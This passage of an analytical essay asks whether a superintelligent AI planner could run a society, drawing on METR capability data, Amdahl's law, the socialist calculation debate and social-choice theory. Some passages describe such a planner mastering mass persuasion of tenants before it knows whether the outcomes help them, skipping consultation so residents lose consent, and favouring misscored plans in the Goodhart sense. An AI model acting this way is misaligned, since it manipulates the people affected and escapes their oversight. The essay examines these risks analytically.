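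*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this extra thinking could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the available computing power grows about 2.5 times. Once AI systems could do as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort would start to grow very fast.

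Progress would grow more slowly than effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, the essay estimates that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's progress. It raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to cover slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, AI effort grows ten-million-fold, far more than required. But that margin depends on the assumption that extra thinking can make up for slow experiments, which it can't do where an experiment sets a hard limit.

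The essay makes its argument about technology and predicts that human decisions will lag behind. It compares fitting a century of technical change into a decade to living through that century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People in such a decade would have a strong reason to let faster systems decide for them. But planning would also be harder for those systems, because evidence about how people behaved five years earlier would predate 50 years' worth of technical change.

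### What AI agents can do now

The research organisation METR tests how demanding a task AI agents can complete without help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and works out the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. This length, called the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, measures a task's difficulty in human working time, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unaided. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. One reason for caution is that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, as an earlier note reports (METR, 2026).

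*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by The Information, the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

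A long time horizon does not mean that an agent works fast. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. This is far less than ten million times faster, because a present-day model does an enormous amount of computation for every word it writes.

The horizon figures come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, where a computer can check the answer, as it can't for a housing policy. METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgement, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing social policy is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program.

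Agents also do worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, estimates that the length of task agents complete 80 per cent of the time is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment for faulty tasks, and nine minutes inside Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. None of these figures limits what a superintelligence could do, and the success rate at OpenAI doubled in seven months.

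### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a fraction w of a planning cycle is waiting, and thinking becomes k times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Suppose that a planner spends 10 per cent of each cycle waiting for people to act and the rest thinking. If it thinks 1,000 times faster, the cycle shrinks to 0.1 + 0.9/1,000 = 0.1009 of its old length, so it runs about 9.9 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make the cycle only ten times faster.

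| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 1.22 times | 1.25 times |
| 99% | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

A housing scheme that took two years to design and eight to build and fill would be in the 80 per cent row. With a planner that thought 1,000 times faster than people, it would take eight years and about 18 hours. With one that thought ten times faster, it would take about ten weeks longer, which hardly matters over eight years.

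AI research may already show the same effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that its AI development was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. By Amdahl's formula, a process can at most double its speed while half of it still runs at the old pace. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

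Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps of a process stay the same, but a better planner might need fewer of them. If careful analysis cut the number of eight-year trials from five to two, it would save 24 years without speeding up any trial.

### How long policies take to show results

Between 1994 and 1998, the United States government offered randomly chosen poor families housing vouchers to move to better-off neighbourhoods. Early follow-ups of this experiment, Moving to Opportunity, found no gain in adults' earnings. In 2016, the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who moved before they were 13 earned about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than comparable children whose families had received no voucher. Nobody could have measured that gain until the children had grown up and found jobs.

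Schooling can take even longer to judge. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, offered preschool to 58 of 123 poor children, chosen more or less at random. Those who attended took an early lead in IQ scores that had mostly disappeared by about the age of eight, but at 40 they earned more and had fewer arrests than the others. The sample is small, but a planner that judged the programme by IQ scores at age eight would probably have closed it.

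Some of the delay in pension reform is deliberate. Sweden's parliament approved the principles of a new pension system in 1994, but the new rules apply in full only to people born in 1954 or later, who began to turn 65 in 2019. A faster planner would have had the same reason to phase in the change, because people close to retirement cannot go back and save more.

### Why thinking is not enough

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In a 2017 essay, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything published about them. Someone has to run experiments, many of which give contradictory results and lead to further experiments, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn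 anything new about particles.

Kelly accepts that AI will greatly accelerate discovery, and denies only that the results would be instant. When he wrote his essay, he could find no evidence that AI performance was improving exponentially, but an exponential curve has since fitted METR's measurements much better than a straight line. His point about experiments still holds, and it applies especially to a social planner, because its subject matter is people, who live at the same pace however fast it thinks.

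Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, starts from similar premises but is much more hopeful. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he names five things that limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics. A city planner would face most of these limits. Families take time to settle, there may be no record of why earlier tenants left, small events can push a housing market in either direction, and tenants have a legal right to notice.

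Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, and he predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He is less confident about economic growth and inequality, the field that matters most to a social planner, because human constraints and complexity matter more there.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the benefits of faster thinking are limited mainly by how slowly people and organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from the much slower spread of those products through society. Factories took around 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. On this view, a hospital given an excellent plan would still need time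 to learn how to use it.

This argument is strongest when many separate organisations decide for themselves what to adopt. It is weaker if a government gives one system direct control of rents and buses, because the system would not have to persuade each office to change its habits.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A planner could test policies on simulated residents. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that simulations will replace some physical experiments, and possibly some in the social sciences. Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and that someone still has to check it against real events, which happen at their own pace. Simulated residents would save time only to the extent that they behaved like real ones.

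Existing data may be more useful, because nobody has to wait for the results. Between 1949 and 1962, Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling in some municipalities years before others. Decades later, the economists Costas Meghir and Mårten Palme compared the pupils' later earnings. This is a natural experiment, in which events happen to create the comparison groups that a researcher would otherwise have to set up. A fast system could search the world's records for thousands of such cases, but it would find only policies that somebody had already tried, on people who grew up in conditions different from today's.

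Early results can sometimes predict later ones. Susan Athey, Chetty and two co-authors showed in 2019 that employment figures from the first year and a half of a Californian job-training programme would have been enough to estimate its effect over nine years. The method works only if the early measure captures everything that matters later, and the Ypsilanti children's IQ scores did not.

The planner could also run many small trials at once, such as testing a hundred rent schemes in a hundred neighbourhoods. This saves little time if the planner needs each result to design the next trial. Small trials can mislead, too. Giving vouchers to 100 families would hardly affect rents in the district they moved to, but giving them to 10,000 might push rents up enough to cancel the benefit.

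The most drastic way to save time is to take people out of the decision. Suppose that three of the housing scheme's eight years of waiting are spent on consultation, permits and appeals. A planner with the authority to skip these steps could finish in about five years instead of the original ten, but residents would lose their chance to consent to the plan or contest it. Robots might shorten the building work as well. Removing officials would not shorten the time residents need, such as the roughly 18 years a child takes to grow up.

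### Where speed matters most

Faster thinking would greatly improve planning where results come back within minutes or hours and mistakes are easy to reverse. Examples include dispatching ambulances, rerouting buses around an accident and balancing an electricity grid, if the system can compute a good answer in time. It would also greatly improve the desk work in slower fields, such as drafting a pension law and checking it against millions of individual work histories. The gain would be modest for rents and job matching, where people respond over months, and slight for schools, pensions and anything else whose success depends on how a whole life turns out.

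Speed matters more when the planner has opponents. Suppose a tenants' association opposing a plan met once a week. A system thinking at 100 times human speed, Aguirre's illustrative figure, would do almost two years' worth of thinking between meetings. The association could still delay the plan by going to court, as long as the planner had to obey the judges.

These differences could also affect which methods a planner prefers. It could send tenants a thousand versions of a message in the morning and know by evening which one persuaded the most tenants to move, but it would have to wait nearly twenty years to find out whether their children were better off in the new district. Unless its designers corrected for this, a fast planner would become expert at persuading people long before it knew whether the move was good for them.

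## Could one system gather and compute what planning a whole society requires?

A planner that learns overnight which message works on tenants still has to decide whether the city's steel should go into flats or buses. Each tonne can be used for only one, the builders can work on only one site at a time, and changing either plan alters the rents and jobs that the other was based on. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central authority could make all such choices together, as optimising a whole society requires.

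### Mises, Lange and the missing prices

Ludwig von Mises, an Austrian economist, started the dispute by arguing that a state that owned all land and industry could not compare costs, so its planners would be "groping in the dark". Such a state might want to build a railway across some mountains. A tunnel would take more steel and engineers, while a longer line around the mountains would take more land and fuel. To tell which route is cheaper, the state needs a common unit for these resources. Market prices provide one because they reflect what other buyers would give up to have the same steel. A state that owns all the steel has no other buyers to bid against, so it has no market price to use.

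Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, point out that part of this argument rests on the limits of the human brain. Mises accepted that a lone farmer could choose between grazing and hunting without prices, because the farmer can see his whole small economy at once. He thought no single human mind could do the same for the countless machines, materials and half-finished goods of an industrial country, which leaves open what a much larger mind could do.

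The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate a market. It would announce a price for everything, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat until supply matched demand. In an essay published in 1967, he argued that computers had made this procedure unnecessary. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy, and Lange answered that a computer would now solve them "in less than a second". He described the market as an old computing device that performs poorly because it works slowly and its price swings cause real gains and losses along the way. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to leave those to the market.

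No government has properly tested whether one system could plan a whole society. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay opposed to the idea, in 1962 Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the Soviet economy, and the CIA set up a special task force in response. The Soviet authorities thought the network would cost too much and never built it.

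### Two readings of Hayek

Hayek's reply to the planners can be read as a computational objection or an epistemic one. The computational objection is that an economy has too many equations for anyone to solve in time. The epistemic objection is that nobody can write the equations down, because no one mind has access to all the numbers they require. Lange answered the computational objection, which is the only one that more computing power can answer. Cottrell and Cockshott recount that the economist Don Lavoie later criticised Hayek for mentioning the number of equations at all, because doing so suggested that better computers would matter.

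Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, mostly supports the epistemic reading. He grants that if we had all the relevant information, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but he denies that anyone ever has it, because so much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who makes a living by using half-empty voyages of tramp steamers has such knowledge, as does an estate agent who knows which opportunities are open this week. Statistics lose this knowledge because they group things that differ in place and quality. For example, a city's records might count two flats as identical even though one is above a bakery that starts work at three in the morning.

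Prices let people use such knowledge without passing it on. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers thousands of miles away use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hayek accepts that one mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same result, but the market reaches it even though each person knows very little.

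Hayek thought that economic totals stay steady because people make new arrangements every day, rather than because many independent choices average out. Goods keep flowing, for instance, because one supplier steps in as soon as another fails to deliver. Similarly, a city's buses may run 98 per cent of their scheduled trips every month because depot managers phone each other to borrow drivers. A planner that knew only the 98 per cent figure could take over the depots, stop the calls, and lose the steadiness it relied on.

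Two further kinds of knowledge strengthen the epistemic reading. The first is knowledge that people cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and most cyclists could not explain how they keep their balance. The second is knowledge that does not exist until somebody acts. Hayek later argued that competition is a way of discovering things, and the Cosmos Institute essay illustrates this with the Sony Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979. Until people could buy one, there was no fact about demand for a planner to collect.

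### The cost of an optimal plan

Even with perfect information, a planner would have to compute the plan. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), estimates how long that would take. It uses linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered in 1939 for planning production. The planner gives every good a weight, then looks for the quantities that maximize the weighted total without using more labour, steel or other resources than are available. Shalizi at first sets aside the separate problem of choosing the weights.

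If n is the number of quantities to choose, m the number of limits on them, and ε the error the planner will tolerate, the best guarantee he could find for the number of steps was proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

When the number of limits grows in proportion to the number of goods, n, computing time grows as n^3.5. Planning for 1,000 times as many goods therefore takes about 30 billion times as long. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about seven times as many goods in the same time, and one a million times faster only about 52 times as many.

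The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to types of ball bearing. In 2012, a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, there are 12 billion quantities, and the solving time rises from one second to roughly 1,000 years. Goods that spoil, or that people need on a certain day, also have to be listed by date.

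In 2019, Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that a different method needs only about n^2.37 steps. In theory, this would cut the 1,000 years to about five months, but the method depends on techniques too cumbersome for practical use. By a rough estimate, the largest AI data centres now perform several billion times as many operations a second as a desktop computer of 2012. That would nearly cancel Shalizi's factor of 30 billion if the low-precision arithmetic their chips do best were accurate enough, and if the work could be split perfectly among hundreds of thousands of chips, which it can't. Even on those assumptions, adding 1,000 dates to the 1,000 locations would again make the plan take thousands of years to compute.

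Shalizi also finds that accepting a rougher answer saves little computing time, because the time depends on the error only through its logarithm. Going from a 1 per cent error to a 10 per cent error makes the calculation twice as fast. He finds that computing only the right prices, and leaving firms to decide the quantities, is as hard as computing the plan.

If the economy consisted of 1,000 independent parts, the planner could replace the 1,000-year problem with 1,000 problems of one second each. But the parts of a real economy aren't independent, because they all compete for the same workers. The planner could ignore those links and optimise each part separately, but each part would then behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would resemble the market disorder that planning was supposed to remove.

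The formula also assumes that the planner can increase or decrease anything by a small amount. But half a bus route doesn't serve people who live along the other half, and a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full. No known method quickly solves every problem with such fixed costs. Still, airlines and grid operators find good solutions to large problems of this kind every day, so the obstacle is less severe than the theory suggests.

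### A balanced plan is cheaper

Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend socialist planning, ask a computer for less. They start from a list of the final goods that people should have and work out how much of everything industry must produce to supply them. Suppose each unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, each unit of electricity takes a tenth of a unit of steel, and people want 100 units of each for other purposes. Making 100 of each would leave too little, because each industry uses some of the other's output. The planner can correct the totals repeatedly:

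- first estimate: 100 steel, 100 electricity
- after one correction: 110 steel, 150 electricity
- after two: 115 steel, 155 electricity
- after three: 115.5 steel, 157.5 electricity

For 10 million products, a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would have taken about 1.5 million years to calculate how much of each to make by the usual textbook method of solving the equations. Approximating the answer with 20 rounds of correction would have taken about three years. Most products need few direct inputs, so the computer can skip the millions of possible inputs that a product does not use. If products have 100 direct inputs on average, this cuts the time to about 17 minutes. If the planner listed each product separately in 1,000 locations, and each listing still had about 100 inputs, the same machine would need about 12 days.

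| Calculation | How the cost grows with the number of goods, n | How many times as many goods a computer 1,000 times faster can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan, Shalizi's formula | n^3.5 | 7 |
| Optimal plan, 2019 method | n^2.37 | 18 |
| Balanced plan, textbook method | n³ | 10 |
| Balanced plan, repeated correction | n² | 32 |
| Balanced plan, skipping unused inputs | n | 1,000 |

Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes another method for producing balanced plans, in which the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the size of the economy. These results do not refute Shalizi's, because a balanced plan is not an optimal one. A balanced plan uses one fixed recipe for each product and ensures enough steel for the flats that somebody has already decided to build. Finding one does not involve comparing steel frames with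 timber ones, or working out whether the city would be better off with fewer flats and more buses.

Planning can be harder still when people respond to each other. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing their own strategy alone, so a planner might want to find the equilibrium that each policy would lead to. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that finding one belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved the same for games with only two players. Researchers suspect that no such method exists, and if they are right, even a superintelligent planner could not find one. But the result concerns the worst cases, and many real games are easier. If no quick procedure can find the equilibrium, residents probably won't reach it either, and the planner would do better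 to predict what they will actually do.

The same reply weakens the computational argument as a defence against a powerful planner. Markets don't compute the optimum either, and Shalizi himself says that fixed costs undermine the theorems used to show that they do. A planner that found a plan 5 per cent better than the present arrangements would have a strong case for more authority, even if that plan was far from the best possible one. The computational limits are therefore good evidence that a planner couldn't find a perfect plan for every coat in every town, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't improve on what people have now.

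### The case that AI favours the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig accept Hayek's account of the problem but think AI may change the answer. They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as those in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes than one whose café belongs to the chain, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she left. When she cannot pass her knowledge on, the chain also gains nothing by owning the ovens, because it cannot use them well without her. In that version of the model, local ownership always produces more in total, as Hayek would expect.

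AI changes this if it can turn what she knows into data. The chain can then own the café and the knowledge together. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés, and α is the fraction of that effort's value she could still produce without headquarters. λ has to be more than 1.6 if α is 0.2, and more than 2.5 if α is 0.5.

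Headquarters also needs to be able to absorb the information. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K at once, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if headquarters can handle ten cafés, central ownership wins when coordination multiplies the value of effort twelvefold. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a multiple of about 1.2 is enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might win even where they fail.

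The evidence in the paper comes mainly from American shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each would stock. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that these trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. The trends could also have other causes, such as mergers and cheaper transport, and a firm can have a large market share without making its decisions at headquarters.

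Avi Goldfarb, another economist, thinks AI could equally decentralize decisions. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he notes that the unspoken knowledge in a franchise is often at headquarters, which understands marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. An AI system that captured headquarters' skills could let the owner of a single restaurant forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. This depends on many people having access to powerful AI, and Goldfarb sees no reason in the model to expect that they won't. He also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

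That doubt matters because a firm plans inside a market. Walmart can work out whether a new warehouse is worth building because land, lorries and labour have market prices, and it can measure its success in dollars. A planner that replaced every firm would have neither advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show how firms could take over much of what markets now do, but Mises's problem appears only when no market is left.

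Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023, against what they call "technosocialism", that prices emerge from exchanges between owners, so a computer that replaced those exchanges would have no prices to compute with. Steven Phelan and Nikolai Wenzel argued the same year that big data and quantum computing would not make central planning workable. Daron Acemoglu agrees in a 2023 Project Syndicate column, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, that a language model could not cope with the kind of knowledge Hayek described. But he asks whether markets will keep using dispersed knowledge if a few AI companies come to supply much of humanity's information. If they don't, a society could lose the benefits Hayek described without anyone adopting a central plan.

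### How much can machines record?

The strongest objection to Hayek is that databases now hold much of the information he thought nobody could collect. He gave the example of a shipper who knows which ships are sailing half-empty, and freight websites now list that kind of information. Phones record where people go, tills record what they buy, and an AI system can read a million maintenance reports to learn which lifts are about to fail.

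Some unspoken skill can also be copied. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom received suggestions from an AI system trained on past conversations. Workers who received suggestions resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices gained most and the best workers gained little, as one would expect if the system was passing on habits the best workers already had. The best workers didn't have to explain their skill, but only because their work consisted of typed conversations that the company had already stored. A plumber's or a midwife's work leaves a much thinner record.

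The Cosmos Institute essay replies with the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She notices his posture and the rhythm of his speech, and compares them with earlier meetings. A system might have the transcript and the repayment record, but somebody chose to store those and not the handshake, so the data already contain a human judgement about what matters. The essay argues that such a system cannot detect when its categories no longer fit the situation.

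This shows that records are incomplete, but not that the manager predicts better. Lenders already use statistical scores to decide on many loans without meeting the borrower, and a bank can check whether its managers or its scores better predict who repays. The essay acknowledges that Polanyi thought theoretical training could never replace a driver's skill, and that self-driving cars now work well. It argues that reading people differs in kind from reading a road, but gives little evidence that the difference will last.

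Another of its examples may even support the case for a machine planner. The economist Israel Kirzner described a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then realises it is only marbles in a plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. Kirzner wanted to show that having the facts is different from being alert to what one could do with them. But computers can search a large stock of known facts for useful combinations without fatigue.

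Rare circumstances are harder to dismiss. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI systems learn common patterns well but can fail on cases that seldom appear in their data. Many households may have some unusual feature even if each feature is rare. If there are 500 unusual reasons for staying put, each applying to one household in 1,000, about 39 per cent of households have at least one of them. Among 10,000 households, each reason would appear only about ten times, which gives the planner little to learn from. The planner might easily understand the situation of the family with the grandmother nearby but still have trouble finding it in the data.

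An AI assistant in every household could learn about the grandmother by asking and pass the information on, which would solve much of the problem of collecting what people are able to say. But people would also have to want the planner to know. Soviet factory managers misreported what they could produce, and Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for that. Auctions can sometimes give people a reason to be honest, but they work best for one well-defined good at a time. Tenants would probably tell an assistant less if they suspected that it worked for the landlord, and such reactions to being planned for create further problems.

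Recording does not answer the part of Hayek's argument about knowledge that does not exist yet. No sensor in 1978 could have measured the demand for a Walkman. A planner could still experiment, as Morita did, and could even launch hundreds of products it expected to fail, on the chance that a few would succeed. But it would have to wait for customers to respond, and it would need some substitute for thousands of people backing rival hunches with their own money, because a single system that trusted its own forecasts might never have made the Walkman.

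### When everyone has an AI

Others would have better machines too, not just the planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention the possibility of a "red queen" race, in which AI agents multiply the situations a planner has to consider as fast as the planner's own capacity grows. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

Their formula shows how this could happen. If headquarters can handle 50 of its 100 businesses and α is again 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.4 for central ownership to be sure of winning. If AI lets headquarters handle 500 businesses, but also lets people start so many new ones that there are now 1,000, the figure is still about 2.4. The computing needed for an optimal plan makes it harder for headquarters to keep up, because by Shalizi's formula it grows about 3,200-fold when the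 number of things to plan grows tenfold.

In the city, each household's assistant might look for a better flat every hour, bargain with employers and form temporary alliances with the neighbours' assistants. A relocation offer that 10,000 families would once have considered over several weeks could set off millions of exchanges in an afternoon. The planner's model of tenant behaviour, built from data on people who move every few years, would soon be out of date.

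It is far from certain that complexity would keep pace. Assistants can also simplify matters, for example by bargaining for 1,000 households at once and stating their requirements in a standard form. Machines that make decisions also leave records, so if an AI system replaces a shopkeeper, the local knowledge that Hayek thought inseparable from the person becomes a file that someone can copy. The argument also assumes that the planner's rivals have machines about as powerful as its own. A single system far ahead of all others could out-compute the household assistants or forbid them. The red queen effect therefore offers much better protection in a world with many strong AI systems than under the singleton that Bostrom describes.

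### Planning everything and planning much more

Both sides of the debate tend to blur the distinction between total central planning and a large increase in planning. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay agrees that total central planning may be impossible, but sees plenty of room for ten times as much of it as there is today, which could do serious damage. Few people would be reassured that a system left some goods to the market if it assigned their home, their job and their children's school.

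Large-scale planning is already common. Shalizi cites the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the Earth through a telescope that showed organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations that direct them by instruction rather than by price. Shalizi expects the areas in which planning works to grow as computers improve. He thinks planning works inside a firm because the firm has a clear, narrow goal, which a whole society lacks.

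A planner can also copy prices from the market that remains outside the plan. The communist countries of Eastern Europe based the prices they charged one another on past world market prices, so they relied on capitalist buyers and sellers for some of the information that Mises said they would lack. A system that planned one city could do the same for steel and wheat. As its territory grew, it would have fewer outside prices to copy, and a planner of the whole world would have none. Mises's objection becomes stronger as the plan covers more of the world, while the objections about unspoken and local knowledge apply even to a plan for a single street.

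A superintelligent planner might choose to keep the market. Hayek observed that even a single mind with complete information would have to use something like prices, to avoid reworking the whole plan after every small change. Such a planner could leave buying and selling to people and set only a few hundred taxes, rents, bus fares and building permits, chosen for their combined effect. This would fit the definition of whole-society optimisation, and it would avoid most of the computation that Shalizi describes, because the planner would choose hundreds of numbers instead of billions. Local people could also keep using what they know. But the planner would face a different difficulty, which is predicting how millions of people would respond to each combination of settings.

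## What would the planner maximise, and how have learned planners performed?

Even a planner that set only a few hundred taxes, rents and bus fares would need a rule for scoring the possible results to choose between them. Economists call this rule a social welfare function. It combines measures of how well off each person or group is into one number for the whole society.

### Two policies, five measures

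Suppose two groups of residents are the same size. Policy A gives them 10 and 2 units of welfare, and policy B gives them 5 and 6. A planner that maximises the sum chooses A (12 against 11), while one that maximises the product, which favours a more even split, chooses B (30 against 20).

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | A |
| Product | 20 | 30 | B |
| Welfare of the worse-off group | 2 | 5 | B |
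| Sum, with the second group's figures doubled | 14 | 17 | B |
| Product, with 20 added to every figure | 660 | 650 | A |

The last two rows matter because welfare has no natural unit, so somebody has to decide how one unit for the first group compares with one for the second. Doubling the second group's scale reverses the ranking by sum but not the ranking by product, since it doubles both products. The ranking by product does depend on where zero lies. Adding 20 to every figure leaves the differences between the policies unchanged, but A then has the higher product.

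Economists often use a formula with an adjustable setting for inequality, η. Each group's welfare x counts as x^(1−η)/(1−η), and the planner adds the results. With η at 0, this is the plain sum. As η approaches 1, it ranks policies as the product does, and as η grows very large, only the worst-off group matters. The choice between A and B switches at an η of about 0.34, so a designer who entered 0.3 would get A and one who entered 0.4 would get B. The designer can't work out the right setting from facts about rents or buses. The planner could ask residents how much they dislike inequality, but their answers would differ, and it would then need a rule for combining them.

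### Combining what people want

Majority voting is the obvious rule, but the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that it can go round in circles. Suppose three residents rank three uses for a budget:

- Ana prefers flats to buses, and buses to schools.
- Ben prefers buses to schools, and schools to flats.
- Cleo prefers schools to flats, and flats to buses.

Flats beat buses by two votes to one, buses beat schools by two to one, and schools beat flats by two to one. Whatever the city builds, a majority would rather have something else. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If residents first choose between flats and buses, and the winner then faces schools, the city gets schools. If they first choose between buses and schools, and the winner then faces flats, it gets flats. If every ranking were equally common, a large electorate choosing among three options would have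 no majority winner about 9 per cent of the time.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. When two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for turning their rankings into a ranking for society can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- It ranks all the options consistently, so a society that prefers flats to buses and buses to schools also prefers flats to schools.
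- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their view of a third.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting breaks the condition about consistency. A system that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second breaks the condition about third options, because where people rank schools can change whether flats beat buses.

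Arrow's theorem would apply even to a superintelligence, but only if it worked from rankings alone. If the planner also knew how strongly people felt, it could add up their welfare, although it would have to compare one person's units of welfare with another's. It could also avoid cycles on questions where opinions lie along a single line, such as how high a tax should be. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out planning for a society, but it does mean that the planner's designers have to give something up, and telling the planner to do what people want wouldn't spare them that choice.

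The planner also needs people to report their rankings honestly. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI-designed economic rules, cites related proofs that voting by rankings gives some people a reason to misstate their preferences unless the rule has other serious defects.

### When the measure becomes the target

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking what it measured when people pursue it as a target. When English hospitals had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some reportedly kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours would not begin.

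A powerful optimiser can run into a version of this problem even if nobody cheats. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the true values do. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, that plan's score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above average, but on average its true value will be only 2.3 above. With a million plans, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4, so the planner finds a better plan but overestimates it by more.

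The problem is worse if a few errors are enormous. A longer search then mostly finds the plans with the largest errors, and the plan it selects may be no better than average. A superintelligence could search far more plans than any ministry, so it would be more likely to find the ones that its objective function scores wrongly.

### Tax planners in simulated economies

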